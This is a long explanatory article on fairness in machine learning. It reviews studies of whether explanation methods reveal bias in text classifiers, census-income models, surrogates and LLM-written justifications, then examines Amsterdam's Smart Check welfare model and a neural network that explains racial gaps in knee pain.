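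| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion, ignoring signs | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, size only | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, with direction | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Shapley values, which are popular in lending, did poorly here, perhaps because KernelSHAP estimates them from a sample of the many possible word combinations in a comment.

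The best methods did well on BERT, but on Qwen3-4B the highest correlation was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in bias between comments. Gradients still helped separate the more biased verdicts from the rest. Wang and colleagues flagged the half of 4,000 Qwen3-4B verdicts with the highest reliance as measured by gradients. Swapping the identity word moved the flagged verdicts by 5.0 points on average and the others by 0.09, so the flagged half contained about 98% of the bias. Some of this success may have little to do with identity, because a model that is almost certain of its verdict barely reacts to any change in wording. Gradients may partly be separating uncertain verdicts from confident ones.

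Asking the model whether stereotypes or biases had influenced its verdicts worked much worse. Qwen3-4B answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000 verdicts, and those 86 were less biased than the rest.

High fidelity did not make a method better at finding bias. A common test of fidelity removes the words that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. On BERT, ordinary occlusion scored 13.2 on this test and occlusion without signs scored 0.8, but the version without signs correlated more strongly with bias. Its fidelity score was low because it ranks words that lower the probability of the verdict alongside words that raise it, so removing its top words can move the model's confidence in either direction.

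**Choosing between models.** A company with several versions of a detector might want to pick the fairest. Wang and colleagues made seven versions each of BERT and RoBERTa, most using an existing technique for reducing bias, and gave each chat model four different prompts. They ranked the versions by average reliance on identity words in a few hundred comments, then compared this ranking with the bias measured on new comments. No explanation method consistently did as well as running the swap test on the same few hundred comments. The swap test ranked the chat model versions perfectly. Attributions did worse than a random ordering at picking the single fairest version. Wang and colleagues suggest that techniques for reducing bias also change how attributions behave, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

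They also tried to predict which versions would have the smallest gaps between groups in accuracy and error rates. Neither the attributions nor the gaps measured on the first set of comments predicted this better than chance.

The swap test needs the same list of identity words as the attributions and often takes less computation, so anyone who can run it has little reason to use attributions instead. Attributions would be more valuable for finding a bias that nobody thought to list, but this benchmark did not test that.

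**Reducing bias in training.** Training normally minimises a model's errors on labelled comments. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for reliance on identity words:

total loss = prediction loss + α × reliance on identity words

A larger α makes the penalty stronger. The researchers tried five values from 0.01 to 100 and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness. The gap between groups in how often the model missed hateful comments shrank for race, gender and religion, and most methods reduced accuracy only slightly. But the researchers chose α separately for each fairness measure, so a single model may not have achieved all these improvements.

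Penalising an attribution during training could hide the bias from the explanation without removing it. To check for this, the detection test was repeated on BERT models trained with such a penalty. Occlusion and size-only gradients still detected biased verdicts, but attention became much less reliable, so it is a poor choice for checking such a model.

### Three methods on census data

The lender in the earlier example has data in columns of numbers and categories, not comments. In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) tested how well comparing groups' average explanations works on such data. They trained models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, using 1994 US census data and 2023 survey data from California and Louisiana.

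Besides the Shapley-value program SHAP, they used LIME and DiCE. LIME fits a small surrogate model around one person. It creates many slightly altered versions of that person's record, gets the original model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the real record. DiCE searches for a small set of changes that would reverse the prediction, such as longer working hours.

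If an investigator drops the signs of the importance scores before averaging them, sex appears about equally important for men and women in the 1994 data. With the signs kept, LIME shows that sex raised men's chances of a favourable prediction and lowered women's.

Papanikou and colleagues then removed sex or race from the inputs and retrained the models. The table shows the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions, in percentage points.

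| Data | Men–women gap, sex included | Sex removed | White–Black gap, race included | Race removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 census | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.9 | 10.2 |
| California, 2023 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Louisiana, 2023 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 26.1 | 15.5 |

In the 1994 data, removing sex hardly helped because, according to the attributions, marital status and household relationship gained influence, much as they did in the model that Begley and colleagues retrained on census data. The relationship column has separate values for husbands and wives. The 2023 data have no such column, and sex is correlated mainly with occupation, so removing it made more difference. How much dropping a protected attribute helps a lender therefore depends on which proxies remain, and attributions can help find them.

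The methods did not always agree about the protected attribute. In the Louisiana data, LIME and SHAP gave similar results, with race favouring White people over Black people by 0.095 and 0.085 respectively. In the 1994 data, the difference was 0.002 with LIME and −0.092 with SHAP, so an investigator using LIME would conclude that race made no difference, and one using SHAP would conclude that it favoured Black people. (The paper describes the subtraction the other way round, but its results for sex make sense only if a positive number favours the majority group.) DiCE's result was the opposite of SHAP's. To turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one, DiCE changed the person's race 66 percentage points more often for Black people than for White people.

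The disagreement arises partly because the researchers applied LIME and SHAP to samples of people with favourable predictions, but DiCE to people with unfavourable ones. The SHAP averages also do not add up to the gap between groups, because that would require averaging over everyone.

Papanikou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the methods are consistent enough to trust to some extent. They replaced the inputs with average values in the order of importance each method gave. For all three methods, the prediction fell faster than when the inputs were replaced in random order. But this test concerns which inputs matter overall, so a method can pass it and still get the difference between two groups wrong, as at least one of LIME and SHAP must have done for race in the 1994 data.

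### Surrogates that fit some groups better

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, examined whether surrogate models have equal fidelity for different groups. They used half of each dataset to train an original model, either a neural network or logistic regression. They used another 30% to fit the surrogates to the original model's outputs, 10% to choose settings, and the last 10% to measure how often each surrogate's predictions matched the original model's. None of the models had the protected attribute as a separate input.

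They tried LIME and SHAP, which explain the model's output for one person at a time, and two surrogates that imitate the whole model. The surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The table gives the results for neural networks in percentage points. The "worst shortfall" is how far fidelity for the worst-served group falls below the overall average. The "average gap" is the difference in fidelity between two groups, averaged over all pairs.

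| Data | Prediction | Groups | Worst shortfall, LIME | Average gap, LIME | Average gap, tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law school | Passes the bar exam | Five racial groups | 21.4 | 12.2 | 7.4 |
| 1994 census | Earns over $50,000 | Men and women | 6.9 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Intensive care | Dies there | Men and women | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Criminal justice | Reoffends | Two racial groups | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

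The often-quoted 21% is the largest shortfall in the study, and several gaps were small. Gaps tended to be smaller when the original model was logistic regression, which a simple surrogate can imitate more easily. SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because Shapley values add up to the model's output. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep explanations short.

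MIT News' *In bias we trust?* reports that fidelity was often lower for minorities, but the group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smaller one. In the census data, a gap of 20.6 points and a shortfall of 6.9 can both occur only if the group with lower fidelity makes up about two-thirds of the records, as men do in that dataset.

The 7% figure for race comes from the surrogates that imitate the whole law-school model. Suppose a law school has 10,000 applicants, half from each of two groups, and the surrogate matches the model for 95% of group A and 88% of group B. The surrogate then gives the wrong result for 250 applicants in group A and 600 in group B, so 350 more people in group B get an explanation of a decision the model did not make.

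The surrogate does not make decisions, so these people would lose a place because of it only if someone relied on its explanation and made a worse decision as a result. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer who sees the model's prediction and an explanation, and they varied the fidelity gap between men and women from 0 to 15 points. They estimate that unequal fidelity could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants, or roughly 35 per 10,000. The estimate is rough because they took the officer's tendency to follow explanations from earlier experiments on a different task. Krzysztof Gajos, a Harvard computer scientist who was not involved, told MIT News that the difference in decision quality was only around 1 percentage point but that such effects can accumulate.

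An investigator who wants to read a group gap off a surrogate should care about the direction of its errors as well as their number. The surrogate's score for each person is the model's score plus some error. Averaging over each group and subtracting gives

gap in the surrogate = gap in the model + (average error in A − average error in B)

If the surrogate scores some members of a group too high and others too low, the errors cancel out in the group's average. This happened in the census data, where LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes but the average errors differed by only 0.8 points. The surrogate would have given almost the right gap in average scores while getting many individual decisions wrong. In the law-school data, the average errors differed by 3.8 points with LIME and 4.9 with the tree, so the gap would have been wrong too.

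Balagopalan and colleagues also tried to close the fidelity gaps. Refitting LIME with more weight on the cases it first got wrong reduced the gap on three of the four datasets, though not to zero. Fitting the tree to equal numbers from each group mostly did not help. When they kept only ten inputs that carried almost no information about sex in the intensive care data, the gap fell to 0.6 points or less, so proxies for sex seem to be part of the cause. However, a gap of up to 6.6 points remained for the tree on another measure of fidelity, which compares how the explanation model and the original model rank patients.

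### Readable decisions for some

A directly readable model needs no surrogate, but a hybrid model is only partly readable. A short list of rules decides the cases it covers, and an opaque model decides the rest. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a hybrid model that predicts reoffending. One rule covers people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes, another covers those with one to three, and a third covers people aged 24 to 30 with more than five. No rule covers anyone under 24, so the opaque model decides all of their cases.

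The study measures this inequality as the difference between the group with the largest share of members covered by the rules and the group with the smallest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues trained about 10,000 hybrid models with each of four learning methods and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. They used the 1994 census data, newer data on employment, and COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida. In several cases, the difference approached 100 percentage points, with the rules covering nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. Differences were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of all cases. With one of the learning methods, the rules for COMPAS generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other defendants.

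This can hide bias from an auditor who relies on the rules. If the rules cover 80% of group A and 30% of group B, the auditor can use them to understand most decisions about group A but needs another method for most of group B.

The problem seems easy to reduce. Jabbar Zare and colleagues changed two of the learning methods to reject any set of rules whose coverage differed between groups by more than 5 percentage points. Differences in coverage on new cases shrank, and accuracy hardly changed. Among COMPAS models in which the rules covered most cases, tightening the limit from 25 points to 5 also reduced the gap between men and women in predicted reoffending from about 22 points to about 16. But equally accurate models still differed in which individuals got a readable decision. The researchers did not test whether people affected by a decision understand it better when a rule makes it.

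### Justifications from language models

A language model may write better justifications for some groups than for others. The May 2026 comparison in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* also tested this, using GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 32B. Each of its 80 scenarios stated a decision about a job, medical care, a loan or a legal case, and had two versions that usually differed only in the person's name.

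The study reports statistically significant disparities on all eight of its measures, including length, tone and how confident the model's wording was. The average difference in length was 30 words. These tests measured only the size of each difference, regardless of which group got the longer text. Any two texts that are not identical will differ on some measure, so the average size of the difference will be above zero. The study needed to compare two names from the same group to show how much the text changes when any name changes.

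The results that show the direction of each difference are more informative and much less dramatic. Of 25 average differences between groups, four were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and about one would be by chance. Justifications for women were 17 words longer than those for men and gave more reasons. Justifications for Muslims gave fewer reasons than those for Christians, but this result rests on only eight scenarios. The difference in length between justifications for racial minorities and for White people was about two words and not significant.

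Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in response length, averaging 74 words compared with 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for another. This may be an artefact of the study's limit of 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, per response. The limit included any chain of thought, which the study then deleted, so a long chain of thought could have left almost no room for the answer.

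*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, from November 2026, shows more clearly where such differences come from. Language models made the same errors in describing how a decision was made for anyone with certain input values, regardless of group. Those values were more common in some groups, which therefore got less accurate explanations. Differences in tone and in which inputs the text mentioned came mainly from telling the model the person's protected attribute. Withholding the attribute should therefore reduce differences in tone and coverage but not in accuracy. Instructing the model to ignore the attribute seems to be a weak substitute. In the May study, telling Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 120B to ignore personal characteristics did not significantly reduce differences in length or tone.

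### Missing tests

*ExplainBench* (Afful, 2025) offers software for comparing explanation methods on COMPAS, LendingClub loans and the 1994 census data. It scores them on fidelity, robustness and how few inputs they use. None of these scores measures whether an explanation reveals unequal treatment, and the hate-speech results suggest that fidelity is a poor substitute for such a measure. The studies by Papanikou, Balagopalan and Jabbar Zare and their respective colleagues also use the same census data, so the evidence for a method that does well in several of these studies may come largely from one old dataset.

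In every study, the researchers knew which protected attribute to examine, which investigators often don't know. They also explained the models in good faith, whereas a party under audit can make an explanation misleading. None of the studies measured whether a person who reads the explanations notices the bias, since even the admissions officer was simulated.

The benchmarks on real data mostly test whether an explanation shows that a bias exists, not whether it identifies the cause. Researchers could run a stricter test by planting known errors in real records, as the SHAP tutorial did in simulated ones, and scoring each method on whether it led an investigator to the altered column or label.

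## Amsterdam: a readable model for welfare checks beside human caseworkers

In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city chose a type of model that people can read directly, so they could see how it reached a score without a surrogate or estimated Shapley values. The city also measured how often the model and its caseworkers wrongly flagged people from different groups.

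When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a Pulitzer Center article written for MIT Technology Review, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the caseworkers' screening, so that investigators would open fewer cases and find errors in a larger share of them. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

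Dutch authorities had a poor record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to risk-profile childcare benefit claimants, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that included gender, neighbourhood, education and parenthood as risk factors.

### A score made of curves

Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that *InterpretML* (2019) introduced and describes as about as accurate as leading opaque methods. Each feature, or input, has its own curve, which converts the feature's value into points. The model adds up the points, along with a few extra terms for pairs of features:

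total = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ gives extra points for particular combinations of features i and j. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the logistic function turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

The training program builds the curves out of many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. It cycles through the features many times, working on one at a time in steps so small that the order of the features does not matter. The curves can therefore bend or jump to follow the data, unlike the straight lines of logistic regression. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that people can plot each curve as a graph and each pairwise term as a coloured grid.

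An invented version with two features and a constant of −0.4 might look like this.

| Feature | Value | Points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses on file | One | −0.3 |
| | Two | +0.1 |
| | Three or more | +0.5 |
| Assets | Under €2,000 | +0.2 |
| | €2,000 or more | −0.1 |
| Both together | Three or more addresses and under €2,000 | +0.1 |

An applicant with three addresses and €500 has a total of −0.4 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would have flagged this one. With two addresses, the same applicant would have had a total of −0.1 and a score of 0.48. Smart Check would not have flagged the application, though a staff member could still have passed it to investigators.

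The model computes each score from these contributions, so they explain it with perfect fidelity. As with the lending models, an investigator who knows each applicant's group can also calculate how much each feature contributes to the gap between the groups' average totals.

### Features, records and label

Smart Check used 15 features, including whether people had applied for or received benefits before, their total assets and the number of addresses they had on file. *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, also lists information about income and housing. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

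An earlier version of the model included age, which the city removed after the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, objected that treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that bias often comes from models using sensitive information such as age or gender. In May 2022, the month the handbook was published, the city's analysts found heavy bias in a model that used neither age nor gender.

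Amsterdam had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by investigative journalists, describes two weaknesses in these records. The city admitted that staff applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training cases also had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.

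### Wrongly flagged applicants

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants, to see which had been flagged correctly. Lighthouse Reports gives four ways of comparing the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
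| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, but the city judged fairness by the second because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

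The city's measure understates the problem for people who had done nothing wrong. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants. The two measures differ because fewer non-Dutch applicants in the data were in that group.

The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found a different pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. This difference suggests that the model did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam and advised the city, had warned that a model trained on past investigations could reproduce historic biases.

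One possible explanation is that the records covered only people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. Suppose caseworkers investigate 100 Dutch applicants and find errors in 47 cases. They investigate only 75 non-Dutch applicants, whom they suspect more strongly, and find errors in 45. If the groups are equally large, Dutch applicants are more likely to be investigated needlessly (53 cases against 30). Yet non-Dutch applicants look riskier in the records, and a model trained on those records will give more points to characteristics that are common among them. Investigating a random sample of applications would show whether this happened in Amsterdam.

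### Reweighting the records

To correct the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to those of people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases.

Suppose the records hold 100 Western cases, 40 of them investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western cases, 60 of them investigation-worthy. Counting each investigation-worthy Western case as 1.25 cases and each other Western case as 0.83 gives a weighted total of 50 of each kind. Swapping the two weights does the same for the non-Western cases. A feature then gains no points just because it is more common in one group. Nationality was never an input, so the correction could work only by changing the curves of other features.

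In tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared. The model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal testing. The difference between men and women remained because the city had not tried to correct it. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew. The city told the journalists that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

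The gap in the last row of the table also grew. Lighthouse Reports overstates the mathematics when it compares this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. A correction can narrow more than one gap even when several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. For instance, wrongly flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow the gaps in all of the first three rows.

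The journalists relied on the city for these figures because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records. They sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could not reproduce its own split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the direction was the same.

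### The live pilot

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations increased, and flagged applications were about as likely to deserve investigation as before. The city's project overview on Openresearch.amsterdam states that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports based its account on counts of right and wrong flags for each group, while the overview gives no figures, so the less favourable account is better supported.

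It is also unclear what human decisions the model could be compared with. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. They may be describing different steps, since according to the register entry, an enforcement employee checked every application the model flagged. This check can catch wrong flags, but it cannot show which applications a caseworker would have flagged without the model.

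The model may have flagged too many applicants because more than half the cases in its training records were worth investigating. A model trained on such records will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Raising the cut-off or lowering the constant would have helped. In the two-feature example, changing the constant from −0.4 to −0.6 lowers the flagged applicant's score to 0.55, just under the cut-off.

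Neither change would explain why the bias reversed. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in the earlier test, and some of the reversal may be chance. Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference without a test of statistical significance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. If the model instead wrongly flagged 30% of the men, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" establish that the model did not discriminate. The city also called the bias analysis inconclusive in its final evaluation.

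### What the readable model added

The Participation Council's objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Raising those objections required a list of the inputs, which the owner of an opaque model can also publish. The curves also show how much each input counts and in which direction, so an applicant flagged because of a third address could point out that the address was a clerical error. The accounts of Smart Check do not report whether investigators or applicants used this information.

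Reading the model would not have revealed who was wrongly flagged. Suppose that in each of two cities, 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have three or more addresses, and the model flags them all. In the first city, 60 people in each group have made an error, so 40 in each group are wrongly flagged. In the second, 75 people in group A and 45 in group B have made an error, so 25 in group A and 55 in group B are wrongly flagged. Both cities have 120 errors among 200 applicants, so a model without group membership as an input would learn the same points for addresses in both. The difference appears only when someone checks the flagged applications and counts the wrongly flagged people in each group.

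Readability is more useful once such a count has found a gap. The city could have averaged each feature's points by nationality, found the features that separated the groups most, and checked whether their points were justified. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which uses the same type of model to control wind turbines, warns that the model's curves may not make sense to an expert. It proposes letting experts prune or extend the model even if accuracy falls. Amsterdam reweighted the records instead, and the public accounts name no feature as the source of any gap, so the city seems to have made little use of the model's main advantage over an opaque one.

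Readable curves might also have suggested groups to test. An outcome test covers only the groups that somebody thought to compare, and the city did not think of parents. If a housing feature added many points, a reader could have asked which applicants live in that kind of household. This would have given the city a reason to count wrong flags among parents before the pilot, though it would still have needed the count to know whether the model wrongly flagged them more often.

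### Stopping, and what followed

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project, but in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council also argued that the method was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had "distrusted it from the start".

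Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against a narrower group, such as women with a migration background. Testing for this gets harder as the groups get smaller, and 1,600 applications leave few in each narrow group. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it was necessary. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot, and the city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

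Some of those involved thought the city had stopped too soon. De Koning wanted perhaps another year of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process it had itself found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. These objections support correcting the caseworkers' bias more than they support keeping Smart Check. A model that finds errors no better than caseworkers do would need to be clearly fairer to justify replacing them, and the pilot did not show that it was.

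The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than staff do.

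Dutch organisations have since worked on a national technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026), a Dutch research report, finds that lawyers and data scientists often still do not know how far statistical measures of bias match the legal test for discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, found comparatively few independent evaluations of systems that public agencies already use.

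## Knee X-rays: where an algorithm and radiologists disagree about pain

In Amsterdam, experts could re-examine an application to check whether the model had flagged it correctly, but doctors have no such check for pain because only the patient can report it. They still have to judge how much of a patient's knee pain comes from osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. Radiologists look at an X-ray for signs such as bone spurs and a narrow space between the bones, then grade the disease on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 (no visible disease) to 4 (severe disease). The grade predicts pain poorly, since some patients with grade 4 have almost no pain and some with grade 0 have a lot.

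Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients with the same X-ray grade. Stress, isolation or other circumstances outside the knee may make the same damage hurt more. The grade may also miss physical damage, perhaps because Kellgren and Lawrence developed it decades ago in White British populations. The two explanations call for different treatments, since surgery addresses only causes inside the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to measure how much of the difference in pain the X-rays could explain.

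### A different label

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US study that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used data on 4,172 participants from up to five visits over four years. They developed the network on 2,877 participants and held out the other 1,295, 16% of whom were Black, for the final test. Participants had answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it fully, and their answers were converted to a score from 0 (extreme pain) to 100 (no pain).

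Networks that read knee X-rays are often trained to predict the radiologist's grade, so they can match radiologists but also miss whatever the grade misses. Pierson and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the patient's pain score. As a side task, the network had to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had scored, which was meant to guide it towards medically relevant parts of the image. A network of the same design trained to predict the grade accounted for 87% of the variation in grades, so the design could reproduce radiologists' grades well.

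The hospital software that predicted spending instead of illness also had the wrong label. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a passage in which Obermeyer, who worked on both studies, and his colleagues call this mismatch "label choice bias". Later knee surgery would also be a poor label. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a 2026 review of 33 studies, found that models predicted surgery more accurately than they predicted worsening disease, but warns that surgery also depends on access to care.

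A patient's report is also flawed, because it includes pain with causes outside the knee. Pierson and colleagues reason that because the network receives only an X-ray, any pain it can predict must have a cause visible in the knee. This reasoning holds only if the X-ray contains no clues to the patient's circumstances.

### Comparing what remains of the gap

Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain than other patients, 97% of whom were White. To find out how much of this a measure of severity accounts for, Pierson and colleagues fitted a formula to the held-out patients:

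pain = a + b × group + c × severity

Group is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and higher numbers here mean more pain and worse disease. The number b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees have the same severity. It follows from the way the formula is fitted that

remaining gap = total gap − c × (difference in average severity between the groups)

A measure therefore accounts for more of the gap if the groups differ more on it and if it predicts pain better within each group. Pierson and colleagues fitted the formula once with the radiologists' grade as the severity measure and once with the network's prediction. To put the two on the same scale, they first converted each of the five grades into the pain score it predicted. They repeated the analysis for gaps by income and education.

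| Patients compared | Total gap | Left after grades | Left after network | Share due to grades | Share due to network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The grades accounted for 3% to 16% of the racial gap in pain and the network for 33% to 56%, so the margins of error do not overlap. The network's finer scale does not explain its advantage. When the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels of the same sizes as the grades, the predictions still accounted for 4.5 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did. These levels matched the radiologist's grade only 49% of the time, so the network was ranking patients differently. Human readings of more detailed images also accounted for less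 of the gap than the network did. Among the 22% of observations with a scored MRI scan, the MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap and the network for 52%.

Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The network accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the grades for 10%. A measure that predicts individual pain poorly can still explain much of a gap between groups, because individual differences unrelated to the group largely cancel out in the averages. Part of the variation is measurement error. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) reports that one person's score has to change by at least 20 points to clearly exceed that error.

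### Clues to race, weight and recruitment site

The formula can overstate how much of a difference in pain is explained by severity. Suppose group B reports 10 points more pain than group A, and its knees look 4 points worse on average. If each extra point of severity goes with an extra point of pain within each group, severity accounts for 4 of the 10 points. Now suppose group B's knees look only 1 point worse, but the network detects group membership from some other detail in the image and adds 3 points to everyone in group B. The network's average scores still differ by 4 points, and an extra point still goes with an extra point of pain within each group. The formula therefore still attributes 4 points to severity, although 3 of them come from group membership.

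This could happen with real X-rays. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* reports that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. Training a network to predict pain would also favour using race, because Black patients report more pain.

Pierson and colleagues checked for this by adding race, income and education to the formula. A one-point increase in the network's score then went with 0.83 points more pain, compared with 0.94 without these additions. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within every racial, income and education group. The network must therefore do more than recognise race, because a score based only on race would be unrelated to pain among people of the same race. The network in the invented example, which combines real severity with group membership, would pass both checks. But a network that recognised race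 perfectly and made full use of it would have left almost no gap, and the real network left a gap of 6.1 points.

The network may also be picking up body weight, which affects both knee pain and the look of an X-ray. The researchers divided patients into four bands of body mass index, and the network predicted pain better than the grades did in each band. When they adjusted for a longer list of factors, including age, sex, smoking, past injuries, recruitment site and the date of the visit, the effect of one point of the network's score fell from 0.94 to 0.77. The score therefore still predicts pain, but this result doesn't show how much of the 43% would remain after the same adjustment.

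To test whether the network relied on clues to where a patient was examined, Pierson and colleagues trained it on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average it accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades. Everyone in each test came from the same site, so a marking or an X-ray machine specific to that site could not explain why some had more pain. The drop from 43% to 31% may mean that site clues contributed to the original result, but the network was also trained on fewer patients.

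**Training without Black patients.** The researchers also retrained the network after removing all Black patients from the training data. For comparison, they trained five networks on equally large sets that excluded random non-Black patients instead. The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much (roughly 20%), and the other five accounted for 4.9 times as much on average (roughly 43%).

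Pierson and colleagues conclude that diverse training data helps a network reduce the gap. They don't suggest a particular mechanism, but at least two could explain the result. Some painful features may be more common in Black patients' knees, so a network needs to train on those knees to learn them. But removing Black patients from the training data also prevents a network from learning that they report more pain, so we would expect the same result if the original network had partly relied on race.

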